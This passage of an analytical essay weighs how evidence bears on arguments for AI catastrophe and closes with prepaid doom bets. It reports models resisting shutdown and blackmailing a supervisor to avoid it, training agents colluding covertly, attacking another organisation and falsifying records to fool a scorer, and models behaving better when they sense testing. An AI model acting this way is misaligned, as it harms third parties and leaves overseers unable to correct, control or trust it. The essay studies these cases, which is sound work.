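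Correction by trial and error also depends on failures, which helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Aircraft became safe because investigators studied crashes, and OpenAI patched its models because they had misbehaved. Suppose that a safety method has held through eight of nine upgrades and failed at one, and that people noticed and repaired the failure. If the tenth upgrade is like the others, a standard rule for small samples puts its chance of failure at (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 18 percent. That risk would be acceptable if people could repair this failure too, and terrible if they couldn't. Barnett and colleagues can reply that engineers would learn from the first failure, so the rate should fall. Their opponents can reply that the step across the threshold may be harder than the others, because it would be the first time an AI had anything to gain from turning on people.

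So gradual progress would more plausibly reduce the risk than eliminate it. One commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI catastrophe by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, judged that three years with near-human AI before obvious superintelligence would make a takeover look three times less likely. That is one person's estimate, but a drop from, say, 60 percent to 20 percent would matter to almost any decision and still leave a large risk. Lawfare's review of the book lists what will happen before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle and perhaps can't.

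The older scenario also helps test the charge that the theory was adjusted. Someone who believed in a single try because AI would improve within weeks should have become less confident as companies released one intermediate model after another, but someone who always thought the speed was irrelevant had no need to. Since the theory looks the same in both cases, we can tell these two people apart only by reading what they wrote at the time.

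### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

We would learn little from even a long run of intermediate systems if a hostile AI hid its intentions until it could win. Nick Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares it with an argument in the philosophy of religion.

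An old argument against the existence of God begins with suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer burning to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The deer's suffering seems to serve no such good, so it probably doesn't, and such a God probably doesn't exist. *Sceptical theists* reject the step from "seems to serve no greater good" to "probably serves none". They argue that humans understand very little of what God would know, so God may have reasons we can't grasp.

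Critics of the AI warning propose keeping a new system in a closed environment, testing it many times and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that a clever enough AI would realise that people were testing it and would behave well for that reason. It might also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. Danaher points out that sceptical theists and those who warn about AI both deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem, and both appeal to a mind much greater than ours.

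Critics of sceptical theism object that it would leave a person who finds a badly injured child in the woods unsure whether to help, since for all she knows the suffering serves a greater good. Danaher suggests that the treacherous turn has a similar but narrower problem. If an AI might hide its abilities, one may already be doing so, and he asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson could be biding its time. He considers two opposite conclusions. One is that an idea with such absurd implications needs revising, and that we should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that the idea is right, in which case Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but says the debate needs a standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously.

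He does notice a difference that helps Bostrom. If God made and sustains the world, everything in it is some evidence of what God intends, so it is odd to say we can learn nothing about those intentions from it. An AI in a closed test environment leaves far less evidence of its intentions, so scepticism about them is easier to defend.

Other differences make testing more promising. To deceive its testers, an AI has to understand its situation, plan ahead and keep its story straight, none of which Watson could do. Until an AI is clever enough to play dumb, it can't hide its progress. People who test every model in a series therefore have a chance of noticing that deception is approaching, though Bostrom warns that the interval may be short.

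Good behaviour is still evidence of safety even if an AI might be deceiving its testers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile AI looks hostile in 5 percent of tests and a safe one in 0.1 percent. A test in which the AI looks hostile then has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of hostility. A clean test has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95, which is weak evidence of safety. A hundred independent clean tests would lower a 20 percent probability of hostility to under 0.2 percent. But if an AI that recognises one test recognises them all, the hundred tests provide little more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to about 19 percent.

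How much we can learn from an AI's good behaviour therefore depends largely on whether it can tell when it is being tested. S.K. thinks that the best current systems probably can, and adds that an AI with no prospect of escape may not bother to try. Researchers can investigate both claims by giving copies of the same AI what looks like a real opportunity to escape and checking whether they believe it is real, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on God.

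## What arguments for AI catastrophe predict in advance

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. But most people who expect this base that view on more general claims about AI, and some of those claims also apply to systems too weak to do much damage. The table lists four such claims that researchers can check.

| Claim | Prediction for weaker systems | What would count against it | What rival views predict |
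|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps getting more capable | Each generation does harder work with less help | Years of heavy investment with little improvement | Many optimists expect the same rise |
| Capable agents resist shutdown and gather resources, whatever their goal | Resistance when a shutdown would interrupt a task, and more of it in abler systems | Abler systems that let people stop them even at the cost of the task | Resistance comes from unclear instructions and ends when people clarify them |
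| Training produces aims that nobody intended | Systems that chase the score instead of doing the task | Systems that keep to their developers' aims in unfamiliar situations | Such faults appear, but engineers find and fix them |
| Systems behave differently when they notice a test | Fewer violations when a system thinks people are testing it | The same behaviour either way | Systems may mistake an odd test for a puzzle and behave worse |

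Confirming one of these claims may add little to the case for catastrophe. If a catastrophe can happen only when a claim is true, then learning that the claim is true gives

probability of catastrophe after = probability of catastrophe before / probability of the claim before

Someone who thought catastrophe 20 percent likely and the claim 80 percent likely can raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 25 percent after learning that the claim is true. Someone who thought catastrophe 1 percent likely and the claim 10 percent likely would raise theirs to 10 percent. How much the same news should move people therefore depends on how much it surprises them.

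### Rising capabilities

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines than itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the broader claim that AI would keep improving has held up. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

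Since many optimists expected this progress too, it does little to show that a catastrophe is coming.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and happen in the spring of 2029.

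Few people who warn about AI have published predictions that are this easy to check, and fewer have checked them. But the 65 percent measures only pace, so the scenario's other ending, in which people keep control of AI, would get the same score.

### Whether capable systems resist shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. He wrote that without special precautions it would also try to break into other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Bostrom argued more generally, in 2012 and again in *Superintelligence*, that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, would help an agent achieve almost any goal in almost any situation. He called this *instrumental convergence*.

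The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the step from there to catastrophe needs more support. An agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on may serve one goal but damage another. Human extinction would ruin many goals. An agent that resists shutdown while working on a spreadsheet might therefore not resist it when its own actions are about to wipe out humanity. To conclude that it would, we have to assume either that it places no value on people's welfare and wishes or that its other goals can outweigh them.

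In a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024, an agent's behavior also depends on what it wants. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it interfered with the button. But an AI might also care whether someone had asked it to stop, much as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting when asked, even though it would rather eat it.

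Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown, and they counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. The researchers then tried increasingly firm instructions:

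| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time |

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from this. The models couldn't have done significant harm, this was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from one model that already had a poor reputation for safety. He thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a little generous to o3 and GPT-5, which complied reliably only after the researchers told them to. The three models that resisted were also the most capable of the thirteen, as Omohundro's argument would suggest. This is some evidence against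 Thorstad's reading, though three models can't establish a trend.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied an earlier version of this experiment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They report that, judging by its reasoning, DeepMind's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they made clear that complying with the shutdown came first, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. When they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, the models complied perfectly.

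This is good evidence against an innate drive to survive, which should have persisted when the wording changed. It is much weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, in which the robot has no survival drive and stays switched on only to win at chess. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the experiment showed exactly the reasoning he had always worried about, because the models had inferred that a shutdown would stop them finishing and, for now, prioritized following instructions even more than finishing. One of the researchers replied that the distinction matters a great deal, because the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if people can override an AI's aims with a sentence of plain English.

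The original resistance is evidence for the catastrophe argument, and the ease of removing it is evidence against. The resistance might have had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the argument is right and 60 percent if it is wrong, since companies train models hard to finish tasks, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ease of removing it might have had a 70 percent chance if the argument is right and 90 percent if it is wrong, a ratio of about 0.8. These are rough judgements, but their product is about 1.2, so the two findings together should barely change a reader's confidence in the argument. Omohundro gets some credit for making his prediction long before anyone could test it. He also said that designers could counteract these tendencies, so a model that complies after clearer instructions doesn't refute him.

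### Blackmail in a staged office

In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a post reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things in such scenarios, including blackmail and corporate espionage, but that it knew of no such case in real use.

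Unclear instructions can't easily explain all of this behaviour. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed to a version of the blackmail test in which Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for the company. Others distrusted the executive because of his affair or made up ethical rules that permitted self-preservation. Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up all contributed.

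Critics of staged scenarios object that experimenters design them to produce bad behaviour. This objection is stronger the more scenarios the experimenters tried. For example, a model might be safe in ordinary use but misbehave in 5 percent of elaborate fictional scenarios. A team that tries 50 independent scenarios then has a 92 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If a dangerous model would be certain to misbehave in the team's tests, this result has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.92, or about 1.1. Under the same assumption, a team that chose a single scenario in advance would have a ratio of 20. To judge how strong the evidence from a blackmail result is, readers therefore need to know how many other scenarios were tried without producing misbehaviour.

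A study published in April 2026 shows how easily people can fit a theory to such results afterwards. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz told seven leading models to carry out tasks that would shut down another AI. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that the models defied instructions in order to protect the other AI. This is alarming, but Omohundro's argument didn't predict it, because protecting another AI helps with only some goals, while keeping oneself running helps with almost any. People could explain the result as an early alliance of machines or as an imitation of human loyalty, but neither explanation deserves much credit unless its author predicted the result beforehand.

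### Aims that nobody intended

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued that training could produce a system with its own objective, which earned high rewards in training but differed from what its developers wanted. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated something similar with an AI trained on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the far right.

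People who reject the catastrophe argument also predict much of this. Barnett and colleagues, who reject it, list *reward hacking*, in which a system gets the score without doing the task, among the most plausible future risks from AI. Both sides therefore expected AIs to cheat on coding tests, so seeing one do it barely favors either side (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). They disagree about how far such a system would go and whether engineers' corrections would hold as systems got stronger.

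The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to the first of these. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity exercises in which each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way.

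Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files over a few days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most could already work out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them, and they attacked to learn how to fool it.

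The investigators had AI systems classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They did not have time to check the results in detail, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
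| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

This behaviour is close to what Omohundro described in 2008. Agents pursuing a goal as trivial as a test score broke into another organisation's computers and tried to gain resources that might prove useful. Each agent had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. Clarifying the rules had worked in DeepMind's maths experiment, but these agents understood the rules and most still broke them once honest work could not succeed.

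Other parts of the record fit the theory badly. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to gain information for the others. Omohundro might explain their willingness to accept this loss by saying that an agent with an impossible task has little to lose, and at least one agent reasoned this way. But that doesn't explain why an agent would go to any trouble for the others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which could be the whole explanation. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings can't confirm Hubinger's account of where unintended aims come from.

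It is also unclear how deceptive the agents were. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and there were only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. But the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

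Hardly anyone had predicted the incident in this form. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got very wrong before she began investigating: the scale, the amount of communication, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another and their efforts to falsify records. The catastrophe argument therefore deserves credit for the general prediction that capable agents would break rules and seize resources in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, but not for the details. An event of that kind by 2026 might have had a 50 percent chance if the argument is right, while 20 percent seems fair if it is wrong, because ordinary reward hacking on a large enough scale could also produce one. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, the largest of any finding so far.

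Cotra writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for measuring that. But she also expects that within six months, by the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. Confirming that forecast would require either a good test of the capability or a real case.

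### Good behaviour for the examiner

Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that systems will behave better when they realise that people are testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment that let them check this. They trained OpenAI's models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a large set of test situations. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the test.

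Bostrom predicted this in 2014, and a system that behaved the same way in both conditions would have counted against his prediction. But a system could show the effect without a secret plan, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. A ratio of 1.5 would be reasonable for the finding itself, which matters mainly because it makes clean results on other tests less informative.

Noticing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and wondered whether the real task was to get past it. The DeepMind team compared this to an escape room, where a visitor told that taking the key will end the game assumes the announcement is part of the game. If the good results count for less because the models noticed the test, so should some of the bad ones.

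### The model OpenAI didn't release

Most of these experiments took place in artificial conditions, but OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a real product that it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model went beyond its permitted tasks and did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations. Without the names or scores, outsiders can't tell whether the decline was large.

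Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safer by correcting its faults from one version to the next. A model more deceptive than its predecessor counts against that expectation, but OpenAI found the problem and withheld the model, which is how correction should work.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and more certainty that the model would stay within its limits. This tradeoff matters more for the catastrophe argument because, if persistence and overreach tend to increase together, companies have a commercial reason to train for the quality that Omohundro worried about. One model is not enough to show that they increase together. Both sides can cite part of this episode as support, so its likelihood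 ratio is probably not far above 1.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September involving a different OpenAI model. During training, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This response was much better than in July, when OpenAI learned of the break-in from its victim, but software can do a lot in two and a half hours.

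### Rare, human-like or both

Barnett and colleagues have two replies to most of this evidence, though they wrote in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents. First, they argue that the bad behaviour is rare, since most chatbots are not antisemitic and do not blackmail anyone. Second, they dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that blackmail, cheating, flattery and a chatbot's praise of Hitler are signs that AIs have "alien drives". They answer that this behaviour is distinctly human, since people do all of these things, and that it fits a theory of "human drives" better.

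The point about rarity holds for ordinary conversations but not for agents with hard tasks and a lot of time. Of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack on Hugging Face was growing, more than 90 percent soon joined in. A behaviour that is extremely rare across all uses of AI can still be nearly universal in one kind of situation, and the catastrophe argument is about situations in which an AI has something to gain.

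The second reply is effective against Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the list. Blackmail can't show that an AI's motives are alien, because it is a familiar human behaviour. But an AI that learned from human writing would probably express any motive in human terms, so we should expect human-like misbehaviour whether its motives are alien or human. Human motives would be only partly reassuring, since people given great power and little supervision have a poor record. Barnett and colleagues say that superintelligent AIs would be as acceptable as superintelligent people if they were morally similar to us, but this leaves open how acceptable such people would be.

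Companies' own assessments are less alarming than the list of incidents might suggest. In a system card published in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as low. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product. Even if the rating is correct, it does little to settle the larger dispute, and far less than a high rating would have done, because almost everyone who fears a catastrophe expects it from later systems.

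### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look together for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of that risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and a concerned group of eleven specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. The participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing the questions online and holding video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

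The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent at the beginning and 0.12 percent at the end. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not due to misunderstanding.

Both groups also expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. By the formula near the start of this section, a sceptic who learned for certain that such AI would arrive by 2100 should raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.12 to about 0.13 percent. This helps explain why progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, and why the release of GPT-6 Astra should not have changed many minds in either group. An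 unexpectedly early arrival could matter more, because it would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 percent respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics therefore largely expected the same troubles, but later.

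One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

The arithmetic of updating shows why doing better is so hard. Suppose both groups accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, either for or against the catastrophe argument.

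| Group | Before | After evidence for catastrophe | After evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Concerned | 20% | 56% | 4.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 55 | 4.7 |

If the evidence supports the warning, both groups become more worried and the gap between them nearly triples. The sceptics become five times as worried, but their estimate starts so low that it rises little in percentage points. An AI accident may therefore fail to produce agreement, even if everyone draws the correct conclusion from it. Reassuring evidence closes the gap, mainly because the concerned group starts with a much higher estimate, which can fall further. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if nobody had found these dangerous capabilities by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried, because years of progress would have passed without them.

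The 2026 incidents are relevant to this crux but don't settle it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days on the attack and tampered with records of their actions. The investigators did not report any agent copying itself to outside computers or surviving an attempt to shut it down. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process ended their runs, and the attack faded. An evaluator would still have to decide whether agents of this kind could have done more if they had tried.

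The sceptics' other leading cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI would seek power in harmful ways. The Hugging Face attack is the best candidate yet for such a demonstration, and the sceptics had said that real-world events would persuade them more than theory. They could fairly answer that the agents sought power only over a scoring program. The concerned group's best cruxes mostly concerned progress in research on keeping AI's aims in line with people's, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra should matter more to them. Evidence that would change one group's views would often not change the other's.

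One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the sceptics' steadiness was evidence against the concerned group's case. If a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, the commenter wrote, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while its opponents could point to the past. Both commenters may be right. The participants seem to have given their peers' opinions some weight, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

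## What bets on catastrophe can settle

Someone who makes an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct can never collect, because she will be dead if she wins. The economist Bryan Caplan gets around this by paying the pessimist in advance. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and repays a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date.

In January 2017, Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, and his heirs can collect if he has died.

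### When a prepaid bet is worth taking

Suppose the pessimist could earn 2 percent a year above inflation by saving the money, and thinks the world will end before 2030 with probability *p*.

1. After 13 years, $100 in savings would be worth 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129 at 2017 prices.
2. The pessimist expects to repay (1 − *p*) × $200.
3. He gains only if $129 is more than that, so *p* must be above 1 − 1.02¹³/2, or about 35 percent.

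Caplan gains at any probability of catastrophe below 35 percent, provided he trusts Yudkowsky to pay. The bet therefore shows at most whether each man puts the probability above or below 35 percent. Caplan thinks the danger is fanciful, but someone who put it at 20 percent should have been just as willing to take his side.

Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should decline the pessimist's side, since she would expect to repay $180 for money that would grow only to $129. Yet a 10 percent chance of extinction within 13 years could justify very large precautions. She should take the bet only if the repayment were no more than about $144, an annual interest rate of 2.8 percent instead of 2. The 10 percent chance that everyone dies adds only 0.8 percentage points to the rate she should accept, less than many lenders charge for the ordinary risk that a borrower won't pay. A bet that doubles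 the optimist's money attracts only pessimists with extreme views, so we can't conclude from a shortage of takers that few people are seriously worried.

Caplan points out that $100 would also double in 13 years at a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, so he sees the deal mainly as a bet that rates will stay below that. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

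Sumner's objection also weakens the 35 percent figure. A pessimist who borrows $100 at 2 percent will owe $129 in 2030 if he is alive and nothing if he isn't. Under the bet he will owe $200 or nothing. The loan is better however likely he thinks doom is, so the 35 percent threshold applies only to someone who can't borrow cheaply. Even at 5.5 percent interest, the bet is no better than the loan.

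### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has twice taken the pessimist's side in bets on catastrophe. In one bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50 percent. Grilo guessed that the annual chance of extinction was one in ten million.

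In 2026 Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan on the same terms and deadline as Yudkowsky. None of the three bets has reached its settlement date. The table shows the real interest rate each pessimist pays if the world survives, and the probability of doom at which he would break even if he could otherwise earn 2 percent.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Repayment, before inflation | Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
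|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in January 2017 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | At least 19% a year | At least 46% |

Grilo compared his bet with investing in shares, which he expected to return about 5 percent a year after inflation. The bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive 60 percent of what Colbourn might owe him, and he expected 90 percent. If he had been certain that Colbourn would pay, the bet would have been worthwhile at any probability of doom below 40 percent. So his willingness to bet is no evidence that he really puts that probability at one in ten million.

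The optimist also has to worry that the pessimist will default. As a commenter on Caplan's first bet noted, Yudkowsky's credit risk is probably linked to his fear of AI. Someone who becomes surer that the world is ending has less reason to keep money for 2030, and may feel it is right to spend it all on prevention. Colbourn said he would bet up to $250,000 but had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment. He had been told that a contract with his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable, and a contract secured by cryptocurrency would have to hold far more than the debt in case prices crashed.

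Collateral can also defeat the purpose of prepayment. A pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if he hadn't bet. A house would be better security, because he could keep living in it.

### Why pessimists don't borrow everything they can

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom by a particular date. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the chance of doom is 50%, because she has an even chance of having to repay the debt.

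Money is also worth less to someone who has to spend a lot of it quickly. Suppose a woman who lives on $50,000 a year can borrow another $50,000 to spend this year, and must repay $100,000 if the world survives. She would repay it by living on half her income for four years. Counting only dollars, and ignoring interest, she should accept if she thinks doom is more than 50 percent likely. But if doubling her spending for a year would add as much to her happiness as halving it for a year would take away, repayment would take away four times as much happiness as the loan adds, so she should accept only if she thinks doom is more than 75 percent likely.

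Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI. He thought that €10,000 in 2024 would do much more good than €20,000 in 2028, because it might help prevent the catastrophe. Someone who believes this could accept the bet even if he thought catastrophe was fairly unlikely, so Colbourn's acceptance depends on how effective he thinks campaigning is, as well as how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

### Sincerity and truth

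A costly bet is some evidence that the person who makes it believes what she says. Colbourn received €10,000 from Grilo in advance and estimated a 50 percent chance that he would have to pay €20,000, so he expected to roughly break even. If he had secretly thought doom was very unlikely, he would have expected to lose about €10,000.

But people may accept a losing bet for the publicity. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could instead have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that he had no steady income and couldn't get a bank loan, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, a rate that might rise. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was, and that he would rather have bet against someone hostile to his cause. Another commenter said that bets made for publicity are a poorer guide to what people believe,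 but praised this one for being public.

Yudkowsky's $100 is even weaker evidence, because he stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on a game-playing AI and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit this pattern by betting Caplan that the world would end.

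Caplan's unbroken record is impressive, but bettors choose their questions and opponents. One commenter pointed out that he could win ten bets against ten economists who expected runaway inflation without demonstrating good judgement on anything else. Forecasters who must all answer the same questions can't build a record this way.

Sincere people can also be wrong, as were the followers of doomsday preachers who gave up their homes. The payment itself will provide no evidence about AI, because on 1 January 2030 people who never bet will know just as well as Caplan whether humanity has survived. The bet is useful mainly because it put a date and a definition in writing, which makes it harder for either side to revise its claim later.

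These wagers also combine the claim that very capable AI will arrive before the deadline with the claim that it will kill everyone. If AI progress turns out slower than Colbourn expects, he will lose in January 2028, but his estimate of a 90 percent chance of doom after general AI arrives will remain untested.

One small bet does separate the claims. A commenter on Caplan's post reports paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human aims and the world survives. If nobody creates one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking for him if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1 percent. This bet comes closer than the larger ones to testing the danger itself, but the two could still disagree about whether the AI was aligned, since the world's survival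 would suggest that it was.

### The mathematics olympiad

Bets on events in the years before a catastrophe avoid most of these problems. The best known is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, 2022). They staked "epistemic credit" instead of cash.

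A gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.16 / 0.08), while failure would favor Christiano by a ratio of only about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano first suggested that observers who trusted the two men equally should give the winner correspondingly more weight. He withdrew this as a rule after a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question.

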